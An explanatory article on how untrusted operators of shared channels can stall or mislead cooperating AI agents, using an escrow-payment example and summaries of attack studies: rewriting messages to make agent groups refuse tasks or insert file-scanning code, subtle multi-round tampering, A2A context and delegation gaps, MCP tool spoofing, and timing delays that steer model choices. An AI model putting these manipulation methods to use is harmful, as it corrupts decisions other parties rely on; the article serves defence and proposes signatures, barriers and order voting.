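# Liveness and safety failures when AI agents coordinate through untrusted shared infrastructure

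## Shared channels, safety and liveness

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. One agent might read invoices while another books freight. When several agents work on the same job, they have to exchange messages, usually through something that another party runs, such as a message server, a shared database or a blockchain. That party, the operator, controls whether messages arrive, when, and in what order.

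If the operator is careless, hacked or has a financial stake in the result, the group can fail even when every agent is honest, meaning that it follows the agreed rules and reports truthfully. The group may wait forever for a message, or it may act on outdated information and do something it would have refused to do if it had received every message. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on separate machines and cooperate by sending messages, worked on both problems for decades before language models were used as agents. Much of their vocabulary carries over, since an agent that is missing a message is in the same position as a database that is missing one.

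### How agents pass messages

Many corporate systems use a central program, the orchestrator, to coordinate agents. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar of the vendor Skan AI, describes a lender that runs this way. The orchestrator splits the work on each loan application into data extraction, risk assessment, compliance review and fraud screening, assigns each task to a specialised agent, and validates the results before they enter the shared state. The agents can also message one another directly or through the orchestrator.

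A message broker only accepts messages on a named topic and passes them to that topic's subscribers. In EMQX's *MQTT Transport*, a vendor's specification for carrying agent messages over the MQTT protocol, the requester publishes to a topic that contains the recipient's identifier, names a separate topic for the reply, and attaches a tag that the responder must copy into its answer. The specification recommends MQTT's "QoS 1" setting, under which the broker delivers each message at least once, so duplicates can occur even when every party is honest.

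Agents can also coordinate without messaging one another, by reading and writing a shared memory or log. In the lender's system, one component stores checkpoints, workflow progress and activity logs. Some agents monitor it for anomalies, and others can restore an earlier checkpoint when something breaks. But whoever can restore an old state can also make finished work look unfinished.

A ledger is a stricter kind of log, an append-only record of transactions whose order all participants agree to accept. Blockchains are the best-known examples. Agents might use a ledger to coordinate transfers of money or rights, because its software applies the transactions one at a time and everybody can work out the resulting balances. Somebody still has to settle the order before it becomes final, and on some ledgers a single company does so with its sequencer.

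Two open standards cover much of this traffic. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google contributed and the Linux Foundation hosts, lets agents from different makers discover each other's skills, delegate tasks and follow their progress without seeing each other's internal workings. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 according to the Agentic AI Foundation, connects an agent to outside tools and data. Both have spread quickly. More than 150 organisations support A2A, up from about 50 in April 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project behind it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

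Neither MCP nor A2A removes the intermediary. MCP's July 2026 version makes the intermediary's work easier. Request headers now name the method and tool, so a gateway can route and authorise a request without opening its body. A2A requires implementations to deliver a task's events in the order they arose, and to give clients following the same task the same events in the same order, but a dishonest operator can ignore these rules. Checking message identifiers for duplicates is optional under A2A. By default, a request that starts a task does not return until the task has ended or needs further input, so an operator can keep the caller waiting by withholding the reply.

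### Four agents and one payment

Suppose a buyer owes a supplier $10,000 for a shipment of pump parts. An escrow firm holds the money, and a carrier moves the goods. Each of the four firms has an agent. The agents vote on whether to release the payment, and they write their votes to a log that a fifth company hosts and none of the four controls.

Under the agents' rule, the escrow firm's agent pays the supplier as soon as it can read three votes for release that nobody has withdrawn, counting its own. If there are three votes for a refund instead, it returns the money to the buyer. The agents keep talking until one side has three votes.

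The four firms want the money never to leave escrow without three standing votes, never to leave twice, and no two agents ever to act on conflicting decisions. They also want the matter to end eventually, with the supplier paid or the buyer refunded.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists call the first kind of demand safety and the second liveness. The terms go back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), in which a safety property states that "something will not happen" and a liveness property that "something must happen". Much later, Lamport described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

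His first example is a message channel. A producer puts messages into a buffer that holds up to b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one, so the number n of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Lamport proves this by going through the steps of both programs and showing that no step can make the inequality false. The proof therefore holds for any order of steps, including runs in which the consumer never gets a turn. He remarks that proving liveness requires ruling out such runs, because the consumer would never consume anything.

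An operator that withholds messages is in effect a scheduler that refuses a participant a turn. The four firms can therefore hope for safety rules that hold however the operator times messages, but they can't guarantee an eventual result without assuming something about the operator's behaviour.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property P as a set of executions, namely the acceptable ones. Write σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite beginning and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

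- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ lies in P.

The first line means that a breach of safety happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be repaired afterwards. Once the escrow firm has paid out on two votes, no later event makes that payment correct. The second line means that a breach of liveness has no such moment, because the missing vote could still arrive however long the agents have waited. This makes it harder to hold an operator to account for a breach of liveness. A wrong payment is a definite event, but an operator that withholds a message can keep claiming that the message is on its way.

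Safety and liveness also call for different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for a statement that no step can make false, as Lamport did with the buffer. Proving liveness typically means finding a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of outstanding votes. If an operator stops delivering votes, that number stops shrinking and the proof fails.

Alpern and Schneider also showed that every property P, in their sense, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let Q be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every execution except those that are in Q but not in P. The intersection of Q and L is then exactly P. If L were not a liveness property, some finite beginning would have all its continuations in Q but outside P. Removing those continuations from Q would give a smaller safety property that still contained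 P, which contradicts the choice of Q. So one can always split a mixed demand such as "the money eventually moves, and never before three agents have voted for it" into a safety property and a liveness property and examine each separately.

The theorem covers requirements on single executions, but some requirements concern which executions are possible. Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), a newsletter post on formal specification, gives the example of a phone that one can always switch off, even if nobody ever does. An owner who wants to be able to stop the agents at any time has a requirement of this kind.

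Safety alone is easy to achieve. If a program that never pays anybody replaced the escrow firm's agent, it would satisfy every prohibition on the list: it would never pay on too few votes, pay twice, or act on a decision that conflicts with another agent's. But the supplier would never get its money, and the system would be useless to the firms. The same post concludes that a system which just sits there satisfies all safety properties. This is true of rules that only forbid actions, but slightly too strong as a general claim. The post also counts time limits as safety properties, because a missed deadline is a definite event, and an idle system misses every deadline.

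To avoid waiting forever, the four firms could add a deadline: if three votes for release have not arrived by noon on Friday, the buyer gets a refund. The matter then always ends, assuming the escrow firm's agent has a working clock. But a buyer who wants the goods for free now has a reason to bribe the operator, which only has to hold back enough votes until after noon. Choosing a different default outcome would not remove the problem, because the operator could still trigger it by withholding votes.

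### Faults and networks

Whether a group can cope with failures depends on the kind of failure. In a crash fault, a participant stops and sends nothing more. In a Byzantine fault, it behaves arbitrarily and may lie, collude, or give different partners contradictory answers. The name comes from a thought experiment about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger on whether to attack. Byzantine faults include crashes as a special case, so they are harder to protect against.

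All four agents in the payment example work correctly, and the operator has no vote, but the operator can still make a working agent look faulty. If it drops every message from the carrier's agent, the other three see what they would see if that agent had crashed. If it changes the carrier's unsigned vote for one recipient but not for another, the carrier's agent appears to have sent conflicting votes.

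Whether agents can tell a crashed participant from a slow one depends on the network's timing, and theorists distinguish three kinds of network. A synchronous network has a known upper limit on how long a message takes. If the limit is one minute and the carrier's agent has not answered after an hour, it has crashed. An asynchronous network delivers every message eventually but has no upper limit on delay, so an hour of silence does not show whether the agent has crashed. In a partially synchronous network, delays become bounded, but only after some time that nobody knows in advance. Agents on such a network can start with short timeouts and lengthen them after each false alarm until the false alarms stop. Which guarantees are possible depends on the network model, and some well-known impossibility results apply only to asynchronous networks.

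When the operator is untrusted, each network model is an assumption about how that operator will behave. If the host agrees by contract to deliver messages within five seconds, the agents have a synchronous network as long as it does so. An operator that permanently deletes a message violates even the asynchronous model, which assumes eventual delivery.

### What the operator can do

The log's operator can alter, delay, reorder or drop messages, insert invented ones, replay old ones as if they were new, and show different agents different histories. Encrypting the connection prevents none of this, because the encryption normally runs from the agent to the broker and then separately from the broker to the next agent, leaving the message unencrypted at the broker. For that reason, *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, points to authentication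 codes or signatures on the individual pieces of a message wherever intermediaries exist. The survey's listed defenses against replay are nonces, which are numbers that a sender uses only once, and rising sequence numbers tied to the stream and to the caller's identity.

To sign a message, the sender computes a value from the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this sender wrote exactly this text. A sequence number is a counter that the sender puts in each message. It has to be part of the signed text, or the operator could rewrite it. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. In a hash chain, every log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes all the hashes that follow. The agents have to keep their own copy of the latest hash, or the operator can alter an entry and recompute the rest without being detected.

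| Operator's power | Which basic tool stops or exposes it | Failure left over |
|---|---|---|
| Alter or insert | Signature: recipients reject text that the named sender did not sign | Liveness, because a rejected message is as good as lost |
| Delay | None | Liveness; safety if an agent acts before a late objection reaches it |
| Reorder | Sequence number restores each sender's own order; hash chain exposes changes to an order already recorded | Safety, if the outcome depends on whose message the operator recorded first |
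| Drop | Sequence number exposes the gap once a later message from the same sender arrives | Liveness; safety if the lost message was an objection |
| Replay | Sequence number inside the signed text exposes the repeat | None while recipients remember the numbers; safety if they forget |
| Show different histories | Hash chain exposes the split once agents compare their latest hashes by another route | Safety until they compare; liveness while they sort out which history to follow |

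These tools are good at exposing what the operator did to the messages that arrive, but they can't make the operator deliver the others. Rejecting a forged vote with a signature check still leaves the group a vote short, which is better than accepting the forgery if a wrong payment is worse than a late one. The tools also can't reveal that the operator dropped a sender's most recent message, because there is no later message to expose the gap.

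### A stall and a wrong payment

Suppose the four agents use all of these tools, the pump parts have arrived in good order, and all four agents vote for release. The operator shows the buyer's and supplier's agents only each other's votes, and does the same with the carrier's and escrow firm's agents. Each agent now has two valid votes, including its own, and waits for a third. The escrow firm's agent polls the log every minute, and each time the operator replies that nothing new has come in. No signature fails, and no sequence number is missing because each vote was its sender's first message. As far as any agent can tell, the other two may just be slow. The $10,000 stays in escrow and the supplier does not get paid, although the firms have broken none of their rules.

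Causing the wrong payment takes a little more timing. At 9:00 the agents of the buyer, the supplier and the escrow firm vote for release, while the carrier's agent waits for a report from the warehouse. At 9:20 the warehouse reports that water has ruined half the parts. The carrier's agent votes against release and gives the reason, and at 9:25 the buyer's agent withdraws its vote. The operator accepts both messages but holds them back. At 9:30 it shows the escrow firm's agent the log as it stood at 9:00, which is genuine but half an hour old. The log has three valid votes for release, so the agent pays. The two delayed messages appear at 9:40. Only two votes still supported release when the agent paid, so the payment broke the firms' first safety rule, even though every agent acted correctly on the messages it had.

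The firms can fix this vulnerability. Before paying, the escrow firm's agent could write a fresh random number to the log and require three signed confirmations that quote it, including its own, with no agent allowed to withdraw a confirmation. At 9:30 the buyer's and the carrier's agents would both refuse, and the operator could not substitute old votes because they do not contain the new number. However, the operator can still stall payment as easily as before. When the shipment is in order and all four agents confirm, the other three agents' confirmations reach the escrow firm's agent through the log, and the operator only needs to withhold two of them.

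## Altered messages and what signatures prevent

An operator that rewrites messages controls what each agent believes the others said. Two research teams measured how much damage an attacker can do this way when the agents run on language models and accept any text they receive.

### Rewriting one agent's incoming messages

In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025), He, Lin and colleagues gave an attacker control over the messages sent to one agent. The attacker, itself a language-model agent, could read and replace those messages but had no access to the other agents, their tools or the rest of the traffic. It had information about the group's task, but not about how the agents were connected or which models they used. Each time the victim was sent a message, the attacker evaluated how well its earlier instructions had worked and wrote new ones to suit the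 victim's role. The victim's replies then spread the effect.

The team built its groups with AutoGen and Camel, two toolkits for multi-agent systems, and mostly ran them on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in biology and physics and two sets of short programming problems. In some runs the attacker tried to make the group refuse the task, and succeeded in 63.8% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the task and how the agents were connected. In others it tried to produce a specific wrong result. On the programming problems, it tried to add a function that scans the user's file names, and succeeded in 73.1% to 98.5% of cases. Shifting the answer to a multiple-choice question by four letters was harder (40.7% to 93.1%), perhaps because the other agents notice a wrong answer more easily than an extra function that doesn't interfere with the task.

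How the agents were connected strongly affected how often the attack caused wrong answers. On biology questions in AutoGen, it succeeded 93.1% of the time when three agents worked in a chain, each passing its result to the next. The rate was 43.9% when three agents all talked to one another, and 40.7% in a tree, where agents discuss in pairs and report upwards. In a chain, nobody after the victim sees the original message, whereas in an open discussion the others can object. But this protection depended on which agent the attacker targeted, and an operator that carries all the messages can target any of them. In the open discussion, altering the messages to the third speaker instead of the second raised the success rate from 43.9% to 95.3%.

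The team also attacked two existing systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, a chain with no step for catching errors, the attack worked in 75.7% to 100% of cases. In ChatDev, it never worked through the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but it worked in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases through the chief technology officer and the programmer. He and colleagues attribute ChatDev's resistance to its fixed goals and outputs for each phase. However, only the technology officer and the programmer take a direct part in the coding phase, so the other two agents may have been poorly placed to insert code.

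### Small changes over several rounds

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, an attack that makes small changes to messages over several rounds, because messages that openly push an agent towards a strange result are easy to spot. The attacker controls some of the links between agents and can watch the group for a long time, but can't alter the agents' internal states.

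The team trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to plan the changes. A search program tried different sequences of changes on a simulated group, GPT-4o scored their effects, and the small model learned to favour the kind that scored well. The model could also leave a round unaltered. Every altered message had to stay close to the original in meaning and style, as measured by two automatic similarity scores. In one physics example, the attacker changed some quantitative relationships in the agents' reasoning during the first two rounds and did nothing in the third, and the group still agreed on a wrong answer.

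The agents under attack ran on Llama 3.1 70B and worked on research tasks, coding tasks and exam questions. MAST reached its goal in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases. A second copy of the model checked all the messages for signs of tampering. MAST scored 67.5 to 82.6 on a stealth measure based on that copy's verdicts, where higher means harder to detect, while the attack by He's team scored 12.1 to 48.5. No way of connecting the agents was consistently safer than the others. On the harder coding tasks, MAST succeeded most often against a hierarchy, at 95.3%, compared with 85.4% against an open discussion, but on biology questions the hierarchy was slightly safer than the alternatives.

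MAST's success rates may be inflated relative to the earlier attack's, because MAST picks its own goal for each task while the earlier attack had to hit a fixed one. The models tested are also older now. When Yan and colleagues ran the agents on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, success fell to between 63.1% and 86.3%, and He's team also found that stronger models in the group resisted better. Current models might resist better still, but attackers can use better models too, and in the earlier study a stronger attacking model succeeded more often.

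Neither experiment gave the agents signed messages to check. Yan's team did not test signatures but recommends them as one of several defences. A signature check has a clear advantage over a model that looks for suspicious text, because it fails after any change to the signed text, however small. It would therefore detect MAST's changes even though they stay close to the original message.

### Signing the context along with the content

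Suppose the carrier's agent from the payment example wants to vote for a refund on shipment 42. It could sign the vote as follows:

1. It writes down the sender S, the recipients R (here all four agents), the task identifier T, the sequence number n and the content c, in a fixed format.
2. It computes a hash H of the whole text and signs it with its secret key k, which gives the signature σ = Sign(k, H(S, R, T, n, c)).
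3. The operator receives the message and changes "refund" to "release".
4. The escrow firm's agent computes the hash of the text it received and checks σ against it with the carrier's public key. The check fails, so the agent rejects the vote.
5. If the check had succeeded, the agent would still have had to confirm that the message was addressed to it, belonged to shipment 42 and carried a number that it had not yet seen from this sender.

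Messages need the fixed format because reordering the fields or adding a space would change a message's hash even if nobody had tampered with it. A2A solves the same problem for agent cards, the files that advertise agents' identities and skills. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the signer sorts the fields and standardises the spacing before hashing.

The agents need to get each other's public keys from somewhere other than the operator. Otherwise the operator could hand out its own key under the carrier's name and sign whatever it liked. The agents must also reject unsigned messages, or the operator could replace a message's text and delete the signature.

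A signature over the content alone would stop the change from "refund" to "release", but the operator could still copy the message to another task. Suppose the carrier's agent votes for release on shipment 41, which arrived in good order, and signs only the words "I vote for release". The operator copies the words and the signature into the log for shipment 42, where water has ruined the parts. The signature is still valid because the text has not changed, so the escrow firm's agent counts a vote that the carrier's agent never cast on that shipment. If the signed text includes the task identifier, the operator has to change 41 to 42, which makes the signature invalid.

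If the buyer's agent tells the carrier's agent to "go ahead", signing the recipient's name keeps the operator from passing this off as an instruction to the escrow firm. Signing the sequence number lets the recipient detect replayed messages. The sender's name tells the recipient which public key to use, and signing it keeps the operator from attributing one agent's message to another when a firm uses the same key for several agents.

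All of this assumes that the identifiers mean the same thing to everybody. An operator that hands out task numbers could give two shipments the same one, and a correctly signed vote would then be valid for both. The agents can avoid this by deriving the identifier from the contract, for example by hashing it. The operator can also present a bare "yes" as the answer to a different question within the same task, so the signed text should include the question or its hash.

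### What the agent protocols leave out

Agent protocols provide only part of this. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification. They used language models to help turn its text into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched for attacks that remain possible when every party follows all the rules and recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard. Three authors reviewed the 15 distinct candidate attacks that passed an automated check and confirmed 11.

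Their attacker is an authenticated participant who obeys the protocol and may be an intermediary between other agents. They excluded attacks on the network itself. Their findings complement the two experiments because a signature does little against an attacker who is entitled to sign.

One gap is in A2A's contexts, which group related tasks so that an agent can remember a client's earlier requests. The specification requires permission checks on tasks but doesn't assign an owner to each context. Any authenticated client that knows a context's identifier can start a task inside it, receive answers based on another client's history and add misleading material to that history. The intruder can sign its messages correctly, so signatures don't prevent this. The agent also needs to check that the signer may use the context, and Lotfi and colleagues propose tying each context to the client that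 created it.

A2A has another gap when agents delegate to one another. It establishes identity for each connection but doesn't carry it in the messages, so each agent knows only its immediate caller. If a user's agent passes a task to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the third can't tell who originally asked. When the third agent requests a credential, the user can't tell which agent wants it, and a dishonest agent in the middle can keep the credential and reuse it. The researchers propose a signed record of the original requester and the chain of delegation, along with credentials that only the intended agent can use. They reported both problems to A2A's maintainers, who have responded and are working with them on the specification.

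In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compared A2A and MCP with two less common protocols, Agora and ANP. Agora lets agents negotiate the format of their exchanges through shared documents, and ANP gives each agent a cryptographic identity that doesn't depend on a central registry. The team rated twelve risks for each protocol, partly by whether it requires the relevant control, makes it optional or lacks it. During operation, MCP and Agora were rated high risk overall and A2A moderate, while ANP's results were mixed. No protocol was rated low on every risk. The ratings are expert judgements based on the protocols' design, with little incident data to check them against.

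The team tested one of the gaps. MCP does not require a cryptographic link between a tool and its provider, so two servers can offer a payment tool under the same name. When the client took the first match and the attacker's server was listed first, all 100 payment requests went to the attacker. When the two descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, 52 of the 100 went to the attacker. These results mostly follow from the selection rules the researchers programmed, so they are little evidence of how often requests are misdirected in practice, but they show that MCP itself doesn't prevent it.

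Anbiaee and colleagues also describe A2A's agent cards as unsigned, which does not match version 1.0.0. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post on the vendor API7's blog, the specification allows cards to be signed and says that clients should verify a signature when there is one. This leaves much of the security to whoever sets up the system. Signing does little to protect a client that also accepts unsigned cards, because an intermediary can remove the signature and then alter the card. A card can also give the address where its verification key is stored, so a client that trusts any such address might fetch an attacker's key.

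| Question | What the protocol settles | What the deployer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Who published this A2A card? | Signing is optional, and clients should check signatures that are present | A list of trusted signers, a safe source of keys, and rules for unsigned cards and revoked keys |
| Who may use this A2A context? | Nothing beyond authenticating the client | An owner for each context and a check on every request |
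| Who first asked for this A2A task? | Only the immediate caller's identity | A signed record of the requester and the delegation chain |
| Does the A2A agent have the skills on its card? | Nothing, because agents describe themselves | A statement from a trusted third party |
| Which provider runs this MCP tool? | No mandatory link between tool and provider | A verified link, or a rule that rejects duplicate names |

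### Valid signatures on late, missing or false messages

Even if a deployer adds everything in the table, the operator can still delay, reorder or drop a signed message, or show it to only some of the agents, without invalidating the signature. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A sets no time limit on a task that has paused for further input, so if the operator drops an agent's signed answer, the task could stay paused forever.

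A signature also doesn't show that a message is true. The signature on an agent card proves who published it, but the publisher can claim skills the agent lacks. Honest agents can sign false statements too. If the warehouse sends its report to the carrier's agent unsigned, the operator can change "half the parts are ruined" to "all parts are dry". The carrier's agent then votes for release, and its signature on the vote is valid. To prevent this, the firms need signatures on the reports and tool results their agents rely on, as well as on the messages between agents.

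Orchestrators create a similar difficulty when they summarise several agents' findings. The agents' signatures no longer match the new text, and the orchestrator's own signature proves only that it wrote the summary. The recipient has to trust the orchestrator or ask for the signed originals. Reading the originals takes more time and computing, but that is probably worth it for a $10,000 payment.

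## Reordering and delaying genuine messages

An operator that leaves every signature intact can still control when messages arrive, and so the order in which an agent reads them. Order matters in many systems. On some ledgers, for example, operators profit from choosing whose trade goes first. Language models add a further weakness because they can make a different decision when they read the same messages in a different order, even if the order carries no information.

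### Why order affects the answer

A conventional program that counts votes gets the same total whatever order they arrive in. A language model reads its input as one sequence of text, and in the usual design it processes each word using only the text up to that point. It therefore interprets the second of two reports in light of the first, but not the reverse.

Message order can also matter because an agent that handles messages as they arrive may write down a provisional answer after the first one. That answer stays in its context, the text the model reads before writing more, and models tend to stick to such answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) examined debates between language models and found that participants ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, depending on the set-up. Many may have had no reason to change, since their partners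 often agreed with them. But positions also rarely changed when the researchers instructed one participant to oppose whatever it received.

Current models still change their answers when the same material is reordered. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models in May 2026. It gave each model the same material in up to six orders and counted a question as flipped if the answer changed at all. When passages of evidence were reordered, the six commercial models flipped on 13% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 40% (ChatGPT 5.4-mini) of questions. Some of this is noise, because a model can also change its answer when it gets the same text twice. On a set of hard medical questions, two Gemini models flipped 20% and 21% of the time when the order varied, and 11% and 15% of the time when it didn't, so the order explains less than half of the flips on those questions.

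*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect. The researchers placed the one document that contained the answer at five different positions among 20 documents, and GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Position barely affected models that reason at length before answering.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Li's team compared average accuracy, so a question that goes from right to wrong cancels out one that goes from wrong to right. Paruchuri's team counted both changes. Li's questions also have a single answer that one document settles, while an agent choosing a supplier must weigh conflicting reports, which is probably harder. On 38.4% of the questions where a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the ordinary version, Li's team found that the ordinary version had failed to reconcile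 conflicting documents. More reasoning also helps when the evidence is hard to weigh, but it doesn't remove the problem. When Paruchuri's team gave Gemini 3.1 Pro more room to reason about the medical questions, its flip rate fell from 41% to 28%.

### The ChronosAttack experiment

Vashagh (2026), in *ChronosAttack*, turned order sensitivity into an attack. The attacker can only delay the reports that an agent receives from its tools, the outside programs it queries. If report i would naturally arrive at time tᵢ, the attacker can make it arrive at

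tᵢ′ = tᵢ + δᵢ, where 0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε.

Here δᵢ is the added delay and ε is the longest delay the attacker can cause. The attacker can't change, add, delete or duplicate a report, or make one arrive early. Vashagh compared hashes to confirm that the contents stayed the same. Anyone who runs a proxy or message queue between an agent and its tools can delay reports in this way.

In each of two tasks, the agent chose between options A, B and C using three reports, and the attacker tried to make it pick A by delaying one of them. When the agent was choosing a cloud backup provider, the reports normally arrived in the order reliability, risk, cost. Delaying the reliability report by 136 milliseconds moved it to the end. When the agent was choosing a shipping partner, the normal order was delivery, claims, price. Delaying the delivery report by 66 milliseconds put the claims report first. The agent could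 revise its provisional choice after each report, and it was instructed to consider all the evidence together and infer nothing from the order of arrival.

Vashagh found the two attack orders with GPT-5.6 Sol and then used them unchanged on three other models. Each model did each task 30 times in the natural order and 30 times in the attack order. In a one-call condition, with 10 runs per order, the model received all three reports in a single text, and only their order differed. The table shows how often each model picked A.

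| Model | Task | One by one, natural order | One by one, attack order | One call, natural order | One call, attack order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Backup | 0% | 83.3% | 10% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Shipping | 10% | 66.7% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Backup | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Shipping | 100% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Backup | 6.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 50% |
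| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Shipping | 13.3% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Backup | 46.7% | 93.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Shipping | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol never picked A for backups in the natural order, but it did so in 25 of 30 runs after a delay of about a seventh of a second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also shifted towards A on backups, but its choices on shipping didn't change. Gemini 3.6 Flash preferred A without the delay and avoided it in 28 of 30 runs with the delay. An attacker could therefore have used the delay to steer Gemini away from A, but not towards it.

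DeepSeek V4 Flash's results shifted by only two runs out of 30 on each task when the reports came one by one, but in the one-call condition the attack order raised its choice of A for backups from 0% to 50%. Claude's backup result was also more extreme in one call than one by one. So an agent can be sensitive to order without provisional answers in its context, and removing them isn't enough to solve the problem. Provisional answers do seem to make GPT-5.6 Sol more sensitive, since its shifts were smaller in one call on both tasks.

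A further test varied the number of inversions, meaning pairs of reports that arrive in the opposite of their natural order. GPT-5.6 Sol picked A for backups in 93.3% of 15 runs with one inversion, which required a delay of at most 66 milliseconds, and equally often with two. On shipping, one inversion worked better than two (86.7% against 60%). On the same task, one inversion reduced Gemini's choice of A only to 93.3%, while two reduced it to 6.7%. The effect depends on which reports change places, so a limit on delays gives little protection unless it is shorter than the natural gaps between messages.

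With so few runs, the smaller differences may be chance. For example, Claude picked A for backups in 46.7% of runs in the main experiment and 26.7% in the inversion test, even though the reports came in their natural order both times. The biggest shifts are far too large to be chance, but DeepSeek's shifts in the main experiment could be.

The study also covers only two tasks with three reports each, in a controlled setting rather than a working business system. It measures how often a model picked A, not whether A was the better choice, so it doesn't show whether a delay could overturn a clear-cut decision. Because Vashagh chose the attack orders using GPT-5.6 Sol, that model's results partly reflect the search for orders that worked on it. The results for the other three models probably understate the danger, since a real attacker could test different orders on the target model.

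### Who speaks first in a debate

ChronosAttack delays reports from tools, but the order of messages between agents can matter too. The best evidence comes from debates, in which several language-model agents discuss a question before settling on an answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of these debates. Agents speak one after another in 42.4% of the approaches, but the studies rarely test whether the speaking order matters.

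*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested how speaking order affects a model's influence on a group. Each group had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. Ten pairings of models answered 798 multiple-choice questions, with the strong model speaking either first or last. On questions where the strong and weak models disagreed when asked alone and the group adopted one of their two answers, the group chose the strong model's answer 79.84% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last.

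The effect on accuracy was much smaller, with 68.78% of answers correct when the strong model went first and 66.43% when it went last. Both figures are higher than the 62.32% the strong model scored on its own. Instructing the strong model to be less agreeable recovered 9.55 points of its lost influence and 1.64 points of accuracy.

An operator could presumably exploit this bias wherever agents respond to whatever appears in the log. It would hold back the best-informed agent's opening message until the others have spoken, so that the first speaker becomes the last. Average accuracy fell by only two points, but an operator with a stake in the outcome would reserve this tactic for decisions on which the agents disagree, where the strong model's influence fell by 21 points.

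It would have to know the set-up, though. Xu and colleagues cite another team's experiment in which later viewpoints had more influence. The agents in that experiment wrote their viewpoints independently, and only the arrangement changed. In a sequential debate, the order also changes what the later speakers write.

In a third design, order hardly mattered. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a leader answers first and consults other agents, one at a time, only if it is unsure. On 500 maths problems, the method got 87.2% right with the agents in their usual order. It averaged 86.9% over three runs in which the supporting agents were shuffled at random for each problem.

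This is weaker evidence against first-speaker bias than it seems, because the leader always spoke first. The shuffling therefore never changed the position that mattered in Xu's experiment, and when the leader was confident, there were no other agents to shuffle. The agents were also solving maths problems, whose answers they could check regardless of who proposed them, and the models were older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Still, the result suggests that deciding in advance who speaks first and having the other agents wait for that message is an easy precaution.

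### Holding messages until all have arrived

Vashagh tested two defences, and the first applies the same idea to every message. The agent puts up a barrier:

1. It lists the messages it needs for a decision and fixes their order.
2. It stores each message as it arrives, without showing it to the model.
3. Once the list is complete, it gives the model all the messages together in the fixed order.

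Arrival time then has no effect on what the model reads. With the barrier, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude did not pick A in any of the 15 runs of either task. Gemini always picked A, but because of its own preference rather than the attack. DeepSeek picked A in 20% of the backup runs and 26.7% of the shipping runs.

A barrier stops the operator from choosing the message order, but the model is still just as sensitive to it. In the one-call condition, Claude always picked A for backups in one order and never in the other. Whoever sets the fixed order may therefore determine the decision. The firms in the payment example could avoid this with a rule that none of them controls, such as sorting messages by a hash of the sender's name and the task identifier. Sequence numbers can't provide this rule because each sender has its own.

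Telling the model to ignore message order cannot replace a barrier. The attack succeeded even though Vashagh's instructions did this, and Paruchuri and colleagues found that a similar disclaimer made little or no difference.

### Voting over every order

In the second defence, the agent asks the model the same question once for every possible order of the messages. Three messages have six possible orders. The agent accepts an option if the model picks it in at least four of them; otherwise it abstains. The six orders are the same however the messages arrive, so an operator that only delays them can't influence the vote.

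In ten trials per task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude never returned A. On the backups task, Claude split 3–3 between A and B in all ten trials, so the agent always abstained. Claude therefore had no stable preference on that evidence, which the barrier's consistent answer had not revealed.

The two defences gave very different results for Gemini. With the barrier, it always picked A for shipping, but the vote returned a different option in eight trials and an abstention in the other two. DeepSeek's vote never returned A for backups and returned it in only one of ten trials for shipping.

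The drawback is cost. The number of orders for n messages is n!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n:

| Messages | Orders, and so calls to the model |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 |

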